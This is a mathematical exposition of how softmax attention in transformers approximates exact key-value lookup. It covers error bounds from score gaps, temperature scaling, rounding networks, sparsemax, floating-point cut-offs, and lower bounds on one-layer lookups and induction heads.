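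$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k e^{-\gamma k^2} \le e^{-\gamma} + \int_1^{\infty} x e^{-\gamma x^2}\,dx = e^{-\gamma} + \frac{e^{-\gamma}}{2\gamma} \le \tfrac{3}{2}e^{-\gamma}.$$

The integral is an upper bound on the terms from $k = 2$ onwards because $xe^{-\gamma x^2}$ decreases for $x \ge 1$. (The published proof keeps only the right-hand side, which is not always the larger one, but by symmetry the left-hand side obeys the same bound.)

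With $\gamma = 3$, the returned number is within 0.075 of the right one for a table of any length. The error is largest at the two ends of the sequence, where there are no terms on one side to cancel those on the other. It almost vanishes in the middle, even though soft attention still puts weight on the neighbouring positions.

Sign codes also benefit from their shape, although their scores do not fall steadily with position. A key that differs from the query in $h$ bits scores $h\gamma$ below the match. A full table of all $2^w$ keys has $\binom{w}{h}$ entries at distance $h$, so by the binomial theorem

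$$\alpha_* = \left(\sum_{h=0}^{w} \binom{w}{h} e^{-h\gamma}\right)^{-1} = (1 + e^{-\gamma})^{-w}.$$

For ten bits, or 1,024 keys, the match gets 99% of the weight at a gap of 6.9, while the general bound gives 11.5. For 20 bits, or about a million keys, the figures are 7.6 and 18.5. The gaps are smaller than the bound because only a few keys score close to the match, and their number grows with $\log N$ instead of $N$.

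When a key is repeated, the error again depends on the length of the table. When the small table had a second entry for c, adding $j/n$ to the scores broke the tie, and hard attention returned the newer value, 8. Softmax on the same scores returns 6.11, because the new entry for c gets only 43% of the weight and the old one gets 29%.

To bound the error in such cases, Yang and colleagues choose the tie-breaking term and a multiplier so that the scores fall by at least $\gamma$ per position from the last match. If the original scores have a gap of at least 1, this works with

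$$\hat{s}_j = 2\gamma n\left(s_j + \frac{j}{2n}\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat{s}_j = \gamma n^2\left(s_j - \frac{1}{j}\right).$$

The error is again at most $4e^{-\gamma}v_{\max}$. This bound no longer contains $n$ only because the multiplier on the scores now grows with $n$. With the first formula and $\gamma = 3$, the example returns 7.985, using a multiplier of 30 for its five entries. For 100 entries, the multiplier would be 600 with the first formula and 30,000 with the second.

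### Noisy queries and Hopfield networks

So far the query has been exact. If an earlier layer computes it with some error, the scores shift, say by at most $r$ each. In the worst case the match's score falls by $r$ and the next-highest score rises by $r$, so the gap shrinks from $\gamma$ to $\gamma - 2r$. *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression* (2026) uses this to show that no attention weight is off by more than $(n-1)e^{-(\gamma - 2r)}$, as long as $\gamma$ is larger than $2r$.

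Another bound, proved by Edelman and colleagues, needs no gap. If no score changes by more than $r$, the attention weights change by at most $2r$ in total. This bound is much weaker for a clear-cut lookup. With 1,000 entries, a gap of 20 and $r = 1$, the argument from the gap limits the total weight error to 0.00003, while the $2r$ bound limits it only to 2, the largest possible change. The $2r$ bound is useful when several entries tie for the highest score, since even a tiny error in the scores breaks the tie and leaves no usable gap.

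A theorem about Hopfield networks expresses the same effect in terms of the query vector. A Hopfield network is a model of associative memory. It stores a set of patterns, and when it receives a damaged copy of one of them, it moves step by step towards the original. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version with continuous values whose update step is

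$$f(\xi) = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the query and the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns $x_1, \dots, x_n$. This is soft attention in which each pattern is both key and value, and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{m}$ gives the usual scaling. They define the *separation* of a pattern as

$$\Delta_i = x_i \cdot x_i - \max_{j \neq i} x_i \cdot x_j,$$

which is the gap in the dot products when the query equals $x_i$. Let $M$ be the length of the longest pattern, and let $x_i^*$ be the fixed point near $x_i$, a vector that the update leaves unchanged. Their theorem says that after one update

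$$\|f(\xi) - x_i\| \le 2(n-1)\exp\!\Big(-\beta\big(\Delta_i - 2\max\{\|\xi - x_i\|,\, \|x_i^* - x_i\|\}\,M\big)\Big)\,M.$$

Apart from the terms for the distances, this is the basic bound again, with $\gamma = \beta\Delta_i$ and $v_{\max} = M$. The cost of noise comes from a short calculation. If $\xi = x_i + z$, the match leads pattern $j$ by

$$(x_i - x_j)\cdot\xi = (x_i \cdot x_i - x_i \cdot x_j) + (x_i - x_j)\cdot z \ge \Delta_i - 2M\|z\|,$$

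because two patterns of length at most $M$ are at most $2M$ apart. This already bounds the retrieval error without any mention of the fixed point, so for a single attention layer the distance $\|x_i^* - x_i\|$ could be left out.

Ramsauer and colleagues also bound how far the fixed point itself lies from the pattern. If both distances in the theorem are at most $1/(2\beta M)$, noise can cost no more than a factor of $e$, and

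$$\|x_i - x_i^*\| \le 2e(n-1)M\exp(-\beta\Delta_i).$$

A Hopfield network can repeat its update until its state stops changing, but an attention layer performs only one step. "Hopfield Networks is All You Need" shows that one step is typically enough for well-separated patterns. When several patterns lie close together and far from the rest, the network settles near a mixture of them, much as soft attention averages entries whose scores nearly tie.

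"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" also proves that the number of random patterns a network can store grows exponentially with the dimension. But the constants are small, so in one of the paper's two worked examples, with 20 dimensions, the formula guarantees only about seven patterns.

The noise term is just as conservative. With 1,000 one-hot keys and $\beta = 11.5$, the match gets 99% of the weight for an exact query. Noise of length 0.1 lowers the guaranteed weight to 91%, and noise of length 0.5 removes the guarantee because $\Delta_i - 2M\|z\|$ is then 0. Yet hard attention tolerates any noise shorter than 0.71 with these keys. The two limits differ because one-hot keys are only $\sqrt{2}$ apart, while the theorem allows for a distance of 2.

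Random noise does far less damage. In 1,000 dimensions, a random vector of length 0.5 is almost perpendicular to the difference between any two keys. It typically changes their relative scores by about 0.02 before the multiplication by $\beta$, so the matching key keeps close to 99% of the weight. Noise causes large errors mainly when it points from the right key towards a wrong one, as it might if an earlier lookup had mixed in some of the wrong key.

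A query can already contain error when a transformer takes it from the result of an earlier lookup. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the error after a layer, with one term for the new error that softmax adds and one for the error already in the layer's input. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ shrinks the first term exponentially but multiplies the second by a factor that grows as $1/\tau$.

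## How can the error of soft attention be corrected?

A soft lookup cannot stay accurate on longer and longer tables unless something about the transformer changes with the length. This follows from a lemma of Hahn's about transformers that meet four conditions:

1. They use ordinary softmax attention.
2. The number and the values of their parameters do not depend on the input length $n$.
3. Their position-wise operations are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
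4. Their position encodings stay within a fixed range.

In such a transformer, changing one input symbol changes the output at any other position by at most a constant times $1/n$.

In a transformer without a mask, this is because conditions 2 to 4 keep all attention scores within a range of fixed width $R$, so no position gets more than $e^R/n$ of the weight. In the first layer, the changed symbol can change the vectors at other positions only by an amount of order $1/n$. In the second layer, each position averages many vectors that have changed by that much and one, at the changed symbol's position, that may have changed a lot but has a weight of order $1/n$. The total change is again of order $1/n$, and the same holds in every later layer.

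In a lookup, changing the stored value from 0 to 1 should change the answer from 0 to 1, as it does under hard attention. With one-hot keys, a score gap of 1 and 1,000 entries, the answer under softmax changes by only 0.0027, the weight of the matching entry.

Yang and colleagues point out that such small differences also make it hard to build large transformers out of smaller parts. If one part represents yes and no by outputs that differ by $1/n$, and the next part requires them to differ by a fixed amount, the two cannot be connected directly. They list four known ways to avoid the lemma, each of which drops one of its conditions: lowering the temperature as $n$ grows, rounding with a network whose size depends on $n$, using layer normalisation in its original form, and letting the position encodings grow. If the maximum length is known in advance, it is easier to choose parameters for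 that length, so that condition 2 no longer holds.

### Scaling the scores

Multiplying every query by $1/\tau$ has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $\tau$. For tables of at most $N$ entries, the *Cookbook* of Yang and colleagues uses

$$\tau = \frac{\gamma}{\ln(8N)},$$

which widens the gap from $\gamma$ to $\ln(8N)$. The general bound on the total weight error then gives

$$2N e^{-\gamma/\tau} = 2N e^{-\ln(8N)} = \tfrac{1}{4},$$

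so if all stored values are 0 or 1, the layer returns something within ¼ of the right one.

For 1,000 nearly orthogonal keys with $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the guaranteed gap is ½ and the multiplier is $\ln(8{,}000)/0.5 \approx 18$. For a million keys, the multiplier is about 32. If the layer also divides the dot products by $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of coordinates, the multiplier has to be $\sqrt{m}$ times larger. With 1,000 keys and 443 coordinates, it rises from about 18 to about 378.

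The 8 in the formula is slightly larger than necessary. With values of 0 and 1, the retrieval error is at most $1 - \alpha_*$, the weight on the wrong entries, which is half the total weight error. Keeping that weight at ¼ or below requires a gap of only $\ln(3(n-1))$, and a multiplier of 16 is enough for 1,000 entries.

The gap affects the multiplier much more than the constant does. For 1,000 keys on a circle, where the gap is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the formula gives a multiplier of about 455,000. Only the few keys nearest the match take much weight from it, so about 91,000 is enough, but that is still thousands of times what nearly orthogonal keys need.

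### Rounding the result

Once the error is at most ¼, a small feed-forward network can remove it completely. Yang and colleagues use

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{3}{4}\right), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

This function is 0 up to $x = ¼$, rises in a straight line to 1 at $x = ¾$, and stays at 1 after that. The attention weights are still approximate, but the layer's output is exactly 0 or 1.

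To use this for the small table, we store the values 5, 7, 2 and 9 in binary, as 0101, 0111, 0010 and 1001, with one coordinate for each bit. Suppose the query for c scores 3 against c and 0 against the other keys. The entry for c gets 87% of the weight and each of the others gets 4.3%. The layer returns

$$(0.04,\; 0.09,\; 0.91,\; 0.13),$$

which $f$ turns into 0010, the correct 2. If we had stored the values as plain numbers, the layer would have returned 2.65, and the nearest whole number to that is 3.

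Rounding cannot replace scaling. If the match has weight $\alpha_*$, a stored 1 produces an output of at least $\alpha_*$, and a stored 0 produces at most $1 - \alpha_*$. These ranges are separate only if $\alpha_*$ is above ½. In the example with 1,000 one-hot keys and a gap of 1, a stored 1 among 0s gives 0.0027 and a stored 0 among 1s gives 0.9973, so any threshold would get at least one of them wrong. Rounding also cannot break a tie. If two entries with different bits share the weight equally, the output is ½, and $f(½) = ½$.

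Layer normalisation has the same limitation, although it can enlarge very small differences. The *Cookbook* describes a trick in which a feed-forward network clips every coordinate to $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, and layer normalisation then stretches them to $+1$ or $-1$, however small $\delta$ is. This works when the sign is already right, as when a network compares two nearly equal numbers, but it cannot recover a value that the leaked ones outweigh. The trick also requires the original form of layer normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation alone. Implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the operation Lipschitz continuous again. With a typical constant of $10^{-5}$, normalisation enlarges differences by a factor of at most about 316, before any learned scaling.

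Storing one bit per coordinate keeps the rounding cheap. A transformer might instead hold a whole position number in one coordinate and try to round it to about $\log_2 n$ bits. Sanford and colleagues did this in later work, on a task that chains several lookups together. Yang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with $\ell$ layers of width $w$ can round to $p$ bits only if

$$(2w)^{\ell} \ge 2^p.$$

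Such a network, with $\ell$ layers of width $w$, computes a function made of at most $(2w)^\ell$ straight pieces. Rounding to $p$ bits is a staircase with $2^p$ steps, and no straight piece can contain the starting points of two neighbouring steps, because it would also pass through values between them. With $p = \log_2 n$, the network therefore needs at least $n$ pieces. For a million positions, two layers must each be at least 500 wide. If each coordinate holds one bit, 20 copies of $f$ are enough for the rounding and use 40 ReLU units, though this number also grows with $\log n$.

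### A complete soft lookup

Bhattamishra and colleagues put nearly orthogonal keys, scaling and rounding together in a one-layer transformer for index lookup. The input is a sequence of symbols $s_1, \dots, s_N$ followed by a position $p$, and the correct output is $s_p$. They write each symbol $s$ as a string of bits $\rho(s)$, and give each number $i$ up to $N$ a nearly orthogonal vector $x_i$ with $\varepsilon = 1/4$. Every vector in the input has three blocks:

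$$\text{symbol at position } i: \begin{bmatrix} \rho(s_i) \\ 0 \\ x_i \end{bmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{request for } p: \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ x_p \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

With 1,000 positions, 1,000 possible symbols and the 443-coordinate sign vectors, each of these has $10 + 443 + 443 = 896$ numbers.

The value matrix copies out the first block, the query matrix copies out the second and multiplies it by a number $\eta$, and the key matrix copies out the third. The request has an empty third block, so it scores 0 against itself and needs no mask. The right position scores at least $\tfrac{3}{4}\eta$ and every other symbol at most $\tfrac{1}{4}\eta$. (There is no division by $\sqrt{m}$ in this construction.) Besides the match, the softmax sum has $N - 1$ terms for the other symbols and one for the request, none of them above $e^{\eta/4}$, so

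$$\alpha_p \ge \frac{e^{3\eta/4}}{e^{3\eta/4} + N e^{\eta/4}} = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-\eta/2}}.$$

This is above ¾ as soon as $\eta > 2\ln(3N)$, which is 16.01 for 1,000 positions. Each coordinate of the output is then above ¾ where $\rho(s_p)$ has a 1 and below ¼ where it has a 0. The feed-forward network rounds each coordinate, which gives exactly $\rho(s_p)$.

This guarantee covers the worst case. With random sign vectors and $\eta = 16.1$, the right position typically gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

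The construction also works with limited precision. Bhattamishra and colleagues allow only multiples of $N^{-c}$ between $-N^c$ and $N^c$, for some constant $c$, so each number takes on the order of $\log N$ bits. With $c = 2$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the steps are one millionth and each number takes about 41 bits. Rounding 1,000 attention weights down by at most a millionth each removes at most 0.001 of the total weight, an error the feed-forward network easily corrects.

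Hahn's lemma does not apply to this transformer because the multiplier $\eta$ and the length of the vectors both depend on $N$. A model built for 1,000 positions will not work for a million, but a model built for a million needs only about twice the width and twice the multiplier.

### Retrieving the most recent match

Repeated keys need a much larger multiplier, because only the tie-breaking term separates the last match from the one before it. The two formulas of Yang and colleagues for this case, which assume an original gap of at least 1, make the scores fall by at least $\gamma$ with each step away from the last match. To see why, let $*$ be the position of that match. With the term $j/(2n)$ and a multiplier of $2\gamma n$, an earlier match at position $j$ scores exactly $\gamma(* - j)$ less than the last one. A non-matching entry starts $2\gamma n$ lower and can regain less than $\gamma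 n$ from the tie-breaking term, so it stays at least $\gamma n$ below the last match. The rule with $-1/j$ and a multiplier of $\gamma n^2$ works because

$$\gamma n^2\left(\frac{1}{j} - \frac{1}{*}\right) = \gamma n^2\,\frac{* - j}{* \cdot j} \ge \gamma(* - j),$$

since neither position number exceeds $n$.

For values of 0 and 1, the resulting error bound of $4e^{-\gamma}$ is 0.199 at $\gamma = 3$, which is small enough for rounding to recover the correct value. When the small table had a second entry for c, with the value 8, these settings returned 7.985. If we store the values in binary instead, rounding returns exactly 8.

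Yang and colleagues fetch the previous symbol in a similar way, without giving every position its own key. One attention head looks for the last even position so far and another for the last odd one, with scores before scaling of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1)^j + \frac{j}{2n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}(-1)^j + \frac{j}{2n}.$$

The last even position before an odd position is the one just before it, and the same holds for the last odd position before an even one. The feed-forward network checks whether the current position is odd or even, keeps the result of the head that attends to the preceding position, and rounds it. Position 1 has no predecessor, so the network returns 0 there.

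With the $j/n$ term, the multiplier grows in proportion to $n$, whereas the soft index lookup needed only $2\ln(3N)$. Yang and colleagues argue that we should not expect anything much smaller than $n$, because Hahn's lemma requires something in the network to grow by a factor of $n$, but they overlook the exponential in softmax. Scaling the scores by a multiple of $\ln n$ multiplies the ratios between the weights by a power of $n$, which is how the index lookup gets round the lemma. Tie-breaking by position needs a large multiplier for a more direct reason. If $n$ scores rise from left to right within a range of width 1, some two neighbours differ by at most $1/(n-1)$, and softmax can separate them only with a multiplier of order $n$. The binary search of Wei and colleagues avoids such small differences but needs one layer per bit.

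### Position encodings that grow

A standard transformer cannot make its temperature depend on the length, but a position encoding can supply the same factor. If one coordinate of the encoding contains $n$, a query that would otherwise be constant can use $n$ instead, which multiplies every score by $n$. Yang and colleagues give both versions for three operations. The table shows how large the entries of the position encoding must be, up to a constant factor.

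| Operation | Temperature of order $1/n$ | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the previous or next symbol | constant | $n$ |
| Fetch from the most recent match | constant | $n$ |
| Count symbols | $n^2$ | $n^3$ |

Counting needs the largest entries in the position encoding because attention gives a count $c$ only as the fraction $c/i$. The query for the quadratic code is then $(c/i,\, 1/i)$, which leaves a gap of only $1/i$ between the two highest scores. Multiplying the keys $(2j, -j^2)$ by $n$ compensates for this small gap, but the position encoding must then contain $j^2 n$. At 1,000 positions this reaches a billion, while the largest number in half precision is 65,504.

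A count can be any whole number up to $n$, so the rounding function $f$ doesn't apply to it directly. Yang and colleagues leave the counts approximate and round only the answers to questions about them. To test whether there are more 1s than 0s, for example, the network looks up both counts to within ⅛ and subtracts. The true difference is a whole number and the error is at most ¼. The result is therefore at least ¾ if there are more 1s and at most ¼ if not, and $f$ rounds it to an exact answer.

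Growing encodings suit index lookup, where the position encoding can store a key that is already stretched. In dictionary lookup, the key depends on the token, so the network would have to multiply the token's code by $n$. No fixed ReLU network can do this for every $n$, because changing one bit of the code from 0 to 1 would have to change the product by $n$, and such a network changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Dictionary lookup therefore needs a maximum length or a temperature that depends on $n$.

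### When small weights round to zero

In exact arithmetic a softmax weight is never 0, but on a computer it can be. Software usually subtracts the highest score from all the others before taking exponentials,

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j - s_{\max}}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{s_\ell - s_{\max}}},$$

which leaves the weights unchanged and, as Bhattamishra and colleagues note, keeps each exponential between 0 and 1. Without this step, half precision would overflow at scores above about 11. With it, the best match contributes exactly 1 and an entry that scores $x$ lower contributes $e^{-x}$. If $x$ is large enough, the computer rounds $e^{-x}$ to 0.

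The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is $2^{-149}$, and anything up to half of that rounds to 0, so the cut-off is $x = 150 \ln 2 \approx 104$. In half precision the smallest positive number is $2^{-24}$ and the cut-off is $25 \ln 2 \approx 17.3$. Some hardware replaces all numbers below the format's normal range with 0, which lowers the cut-offs. The last column shows the multiplier that nearly orthogonal keys with a gap of ½ need to reach the standard cut-off.

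| Format | Cut-off | Cut-off without numbers below the normal range | Multiplier for a gap of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 104.0 | 87.3 | 208 |
| bfloat16 | 92.9 | 87.3 | 186 |
| Half precision | 17.3 | 9.7 | 35 |

Beyond the cut-off, every wrong entry gets a weight of exactly 0, so softmax gives the same weights as average-hard attention. The *Cookbook* mentions this as one way to correct the error. Unlike the other multipliers, the multiplier needed here does not depend on the length of the table, because any number of zeros adds up to 0. Software often computes softmax in 32 bits even if the model stores its numbers in 16, so the larger multiplier is safer.

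Bates's code for simulating Turing machines multiplies the scores by 9,999. In 32-bit arithmetic, this gives exactly the weights of average-hard attention whenever the best score leads by more than about 0.0104.

The returned value often becomes exact well before the weights do. Suppose the match stores 1 and 999 other entries store −1. At a gap of 25, the wrong entries contribute so little in total that the result rounds to 1 in 32-bit precision. But if the match stores 0, the layer returns a tiny non-zero number, because 32-bit numbers are spaced finely enough near 0 to represent the error.

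These multipliers cause no problems in a hand-built model, but they would hinder training. When one weight is exactly 1 and the rest are 0, small changes to the scores don't affect the output, so the scores' gradient is zero and gradient descent can't improve them.

### Weighting functions with true zeros

Instead of relying on rounding, a designer can replace softmax with a function that produces zeros in exact arithmetic. *Sparsemax* subtracts a threshold $\theta$ from every score and sets negative results to 0:

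$$\alpha_j = \max(s_j - \theta,\, 0), \qquad \text{with } \theta \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j \alpha_j = 1.$$

These are the weights closest to the scores, in ordinary distance, among all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

Suppose the highest score, $s_*$, exceeds every other score by at least 1. The threshold $\theta = s_* - 1$ then gives the top entry a weight of exactly 1 and every other entry a weight of 0, since the other scores are at most $s_* - 1$. These weights add up to 1, so the threshold is correct. Sparsemax is therefore exactly one-hot once the gap reaches 1. In the small table with one-hot keys, the scores for c are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so sparsemax returns 2, whereas softmax returned 4.62.

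Smaller gaps also do less harm than under softmax. If the gap $\gamma$ is below 1, the worst case is that all $n - 1$ wrong entries score exactly $\gamma$ below the match. Each of them then gets $\alpha_* - \gamma$, and since the weights add up to 1,

$$\alpha_* + (n-1)(\alpha_* - \gamma) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha_* = \gamma + \frac{1 - \gamma}{n}.$$

With sparsemax, the matching key always gets a weight of at least $\gamma$, however long the table is. Nearly orthogonal sign vectors have a gap of at least 0.75, so sparsemax followed by $f$ gives an exact lookup without scaling, provided the layer doesn't divide by $\sqrt{m}$. Multiplying the queries by 4/3 makes the weights themselves exact. Softmax needs a multiplier of about 10.7 to guarantee a weight of ¾ with 1,000 of these keys, and more for longer tables.

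Sparsemax belongs to a family of functions, known as *entmax*, with a parameter $a > 1$:

$$\alpha_j = \max\big((a-1)s_j - \theta,\, 0\big)^{1/(a-1)}.$$

By the same argument, these weights become one-hot once the gap reaches $1/(a-1)$. This threshold is 1 for sparsemax ($a = 2$) and 2 for $a = 1.5$. As $a$ approaches 1, the function approaches softmax and the threshold grows without bound.

Neither function helps when entries tie, since equal scores still get equal weights. Both still need scaling when the gap is tiny. With a thousand keys on a circle, the scores must be multiplied by about 51,000 before sparsemax becomes one-hot. Training is also harder, because an entry with a weight of 0 gets no gradient, even if the layer should have picked it.

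### Errors across several layers

When a transformer chains several lookups, the final error for a fixed input approaches 0 as the temperature goes to 0. This is because softmax approaches average-hard attention and every other operation is continuous, so the network's output approaches that of its hard-attention counterpart. Yang and colleagues suspect that many researchers rely on this simple argument, but it doesn't establish how low the temperature has to be.

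They answer this for any average-hard transformer whose attention layers all have a gap of at least $\gamma$. Let $x_{\max}$ be the size of the largest entry in the input vectors, or 1 if that is larger, and let $\delta_\ell$ be the error after layer $\ell$. For small errors and $\tau \le 1$, there is a constant $K$ such that

$$\delta_\ell \le a + r\,\delta_{\ell-1}, \qquad a = K x_{\max}\, n\, e^{-\gamma/\tau}, \qquad r = \frac{K x_{\max}^2}{\tau}.$$

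Here $a$ bounds the error that softmax adds, and $r$ bounds the magnification of earlier error. This magnification grows at low temperatures because they exaggerate small mistakes in the scores. Suppose two entries should tie but their scores differ by 0.01. With a multiplier of 18, the weights are 54% and 46%, close to the equal split that average-hard attention would give. With a multiplier of 200, they are 88% and 12%.

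Applying the inequality to $L$ layers, starting from an exact input, gives

$$\delta_L \le a\left(1 + r + \dots + r^{L-1}\right) \le L\,a\,r^{L-1}.$$

This contains $e^{-\gamma/\tau}$ from $a$ and a factor of $1/\tau^{L-1}$ from the powers of $r$. An exponential eventually outweighs any fixed power, so lowering the temperature does reduce the error in the end. Yang and colleagues conclude that a temperature with

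$$\frac{1}{\tau} = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{n\,x_{\max}}{\gamma}\right)$$

is low enough to keep the final error below any target that shrinks no faster than a power of $1/n$.

As an illustration, take $n = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = ½$, $x_{\max} = 1$ and $K = 10$, and ask for a final error of at most ¼. The bound $L\,a\,r^{L-1}$ then requires these multipliers:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
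| $1/\tau$ | 21 | 34 | 63 | 125 |

Yang and colleagues warn that the constant in their theorem depends exponentially on the number of layers, but their proof appears to give a weaker dependence. The constant $K$ can itself grow exponentially with depth, because each layer may enlarge the numbers that pass through it, but $1/\tau$ depends only on the logarithm of $K$. By this reasoning, the multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

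A small gap $\gamma$ usually increases the required multiplier more than depth does. If $\gamma$ shrinks as $1/n^k$, the multiplier grows as $n^k \log n$. The constructions in *Transformers as Transducers* have gaps of order $1/n^3$, so their soft versions need multipliers of order $n^3 \log n$, which is several billion at 1,000 positions before any constant factor.

Rounding after every layer stops the error from building up. If each lookup returns bits and the feed-forward network rounds them to exactly 0 or 1, the next layer starts with $\delta_{\ell-1} = 0$, and a chain of ten index lookups needs the same multiplier as a single one. This works only if the designer knows in advance which values a coordinate can take. An average-hard transformer may also pass on averages such as ⅓ or 2/7, and the number of possible averages grows with the length of the input. For those values, only a lower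 temperature can limit the error.

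## When is one attention layer enough, and could a fixed-size memory do the same?

The number of attention layers a lookup needs depends on how the table is laid out. If each key shares a position with its value, one small layer is enough. Hampe and colleagues measure the layer's size by the product $hdp$ of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the bits per number. Their circle construction has one head and an embedding dimension of four, so $hdp$ grows only with $\log N$.

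In the other layout, keys and values take turns, as in a, 5, b, 7, c, 2, d, 9, c. For this case Hampe and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer must have

$$hdp \ge \tfrac{1}{3} N \log_2 N.$$

For 1,000 keys, the right-hand side is 3,322, so a single head with 16-bit numbers needs at least 208 coordinates. For a million keys, it needs at least about 415,000 coordinates.

The bound holds for soft and average-hard attention, for any position encoding and for a feedforward network of any size. It assumes that rounding the outputs of the embeddings and attention heads to rational numbers of $p$ bits does not change any answer. Some limit on precision is necessary, because a single number of unlimited precision could hold the whole table.

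### Why one small layer fails

The proof adapts an argument from *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024). Suppose the dictionary contains all $N$ keys and the target is always key 0. Alice knows the list of values and Bob knows the list of keys. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name the value stored with key 0.

1. Alice's message needs at least $N \log_2 N$ bits. There are $N^N$ possible lists of values, so with a shorter message two different lists would look the same to Bob. The two lists differ in some place. If key 0 is in that place, Bob gives the same answer for both lists, and one of his answers is wrong.

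2. A one-layer transformer gives Alice a way to write her message. The output of each head at the last position is a fraction whose sums split into her positions ($A$) and his ($B$):

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in A} e^{s_j} v_j + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{s_j} + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j}}$$

The target never changes, so Alice and Bob both know the query, and Alice can compute her two sums alone. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her value vectors and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds his own sums and runs the rest of the network.

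3. Rounding each of these numbers to $3p$ bits is accurate enough, so the message takes about $3hdp$ bits. (The logarithm makes it $d + 1$ numbers per head instead of $d$, which hardly affects the bound.) Since the message needs $N \log_2 N$ bits, the theorem follows.

The same argument gives a lower bound of $\tfrac{1}{3} n \log_2 N$ for dictionaries with $n$ entries. In the large example, with 100 entries and 1,000 possible keys, the bound is 332, and a single head with 21 coordinates of 16 bits would satisfy it. The bound therefore describes how the required size grows with the dictionary, and it doesn't rule out a one-layer lookup in a model of ordinary width.

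The argument fails if keys and values share positions, since Alice would need Bob's keys to compute her scores. It also fails for index lookup, where the query contains the position that Bob wants. Bob would have to send that position to Alice first, and once he can send messages, he can ask for the entry in about $\log_2 N$ bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues need only one layer for soft index lookup, but they had left open whether one small layer could also do dictionary lookup. Their protocol for one-layer transformers let both parties send messages, which makes the problem too easy to give a useful bound.

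### Copying the whole table

One layer can match the lower bound up to a constant factor. Hampe and colleagues give a construction with $2N + 2$ coordinates in which the attention layer copies the entire input into one vector and the feedforward network does the entire lookup.

Number the tokens from 1 to $N$, and let $t_j$ be the number of the token at position $j$. Each position holds a one-hot vector for its place in the input, and one more coordinate with $\ln t_j$. Every query is the number 1 and every key is $\ln t_j$, so softmax gives position $j$ the weight

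$$\frac{e^{\ln t_j}}{\sum_\ell e^{\ln t_\ell}} = \frac{t_j}{\sum_\ell t_\ell}.$$

The values are the one-hot position vectors, so each weight ends up in a coordinate of its own. In the small table, let 2, 5 and 7 keep their own numbers, let 9 have number 8, and let a, b, c and d have numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6. The layer then returns

$$\tfrac{1}{40}\,(1, 5, 3, 7, 4, 2, 6, 8, 4).$$

These weights determine the token numbers only up to a common factor. The feedforward network therefore also needs the target's own number, which is still available because the layer adds its input to its output. Here that number is 4 and its weight is 4/40, so the total is 40. The network finds the key with the same weight as the target, and the next weight, 2/40, stands for the answer 2.

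For 1,000 keys this takes 2,002 coordinates of $O(\log N)$ bits each, and a feedforward network whose size grows as a power of $N$.

### Two layers and seven coordinates

With a second attention layer, seven coordinates are enough for any $N$. Two start out empty, two encode the position's token as a point on a circle, and two encode the number of the pair it belongs to in the same way. The last is a flag that is 1 for keys and the target, and 0 for values.

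In the first layer, the attention queries and keys contain only the pair number. Each table key therefore ties with its own value for the highest attention score, and average-hard attention writes the average of their two token codes into the empty coordinates. The feedforward network doubles this average and subtracts the position's own code, which leaves the code of the other member of the pair. The position with 2 now also holds c. The target has no partner, so it gets a copy of its own code.

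The second layer compares the target with these copied codes. The query also has $-1$ as a third coordinate, which is multiplied by the flag in the keys and lowers the score of every flagged position by 1. If the eight symbols a, b, c, d, 5, 7, 2 and 9 are evenly spaced around the circle in that order, the dot products are as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
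| Symbol | a | 5 | b | 7 | c | 2 | d | 9 | c |
| Copied symbol | 5 | a | 7 | b | 2 | c | 9 | d | c |
| Flag | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | −1 | 0 | −1.71 | 0.71 | −2 | 1 | −1.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

Position 6 has the highest attention score, so the head returns the symbol there, 2. Without the flag, position 9 would tie with it, and so would any key whose value was c.

Even with 32-bit numbers, $hdp$ is only 224 in each layer, while a single layer needs 3,322 for 1,000 keys. The lower bound doesn't apply here because the first layer mixes Bob's keys into the vectors at Alice's positions, so she can no longer compute her sums alone. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that no equally short protocol exists for two-layer transformers in general.

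### Induction heads

The same two steps appear in *induction heads*, which researchers first described in small trained language models. An induction head finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and predicts the symbol that followed it. For the sequence baebcabebdea, which ends in a, it predicts b, because b follows the most recent earlier a. This is a dictionary lookup in which each symbol is a key and the next symbol is its value. Keys can repeat, and the lookup uses the latest match.

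In the first layer, each position copies the symbol before it. The second layer finds the latest position whose copied symbol equals the current one, and returns the symbol at that position. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, even without feedforward networks. The first layer's attention can depend only on position, and the second's only on content.

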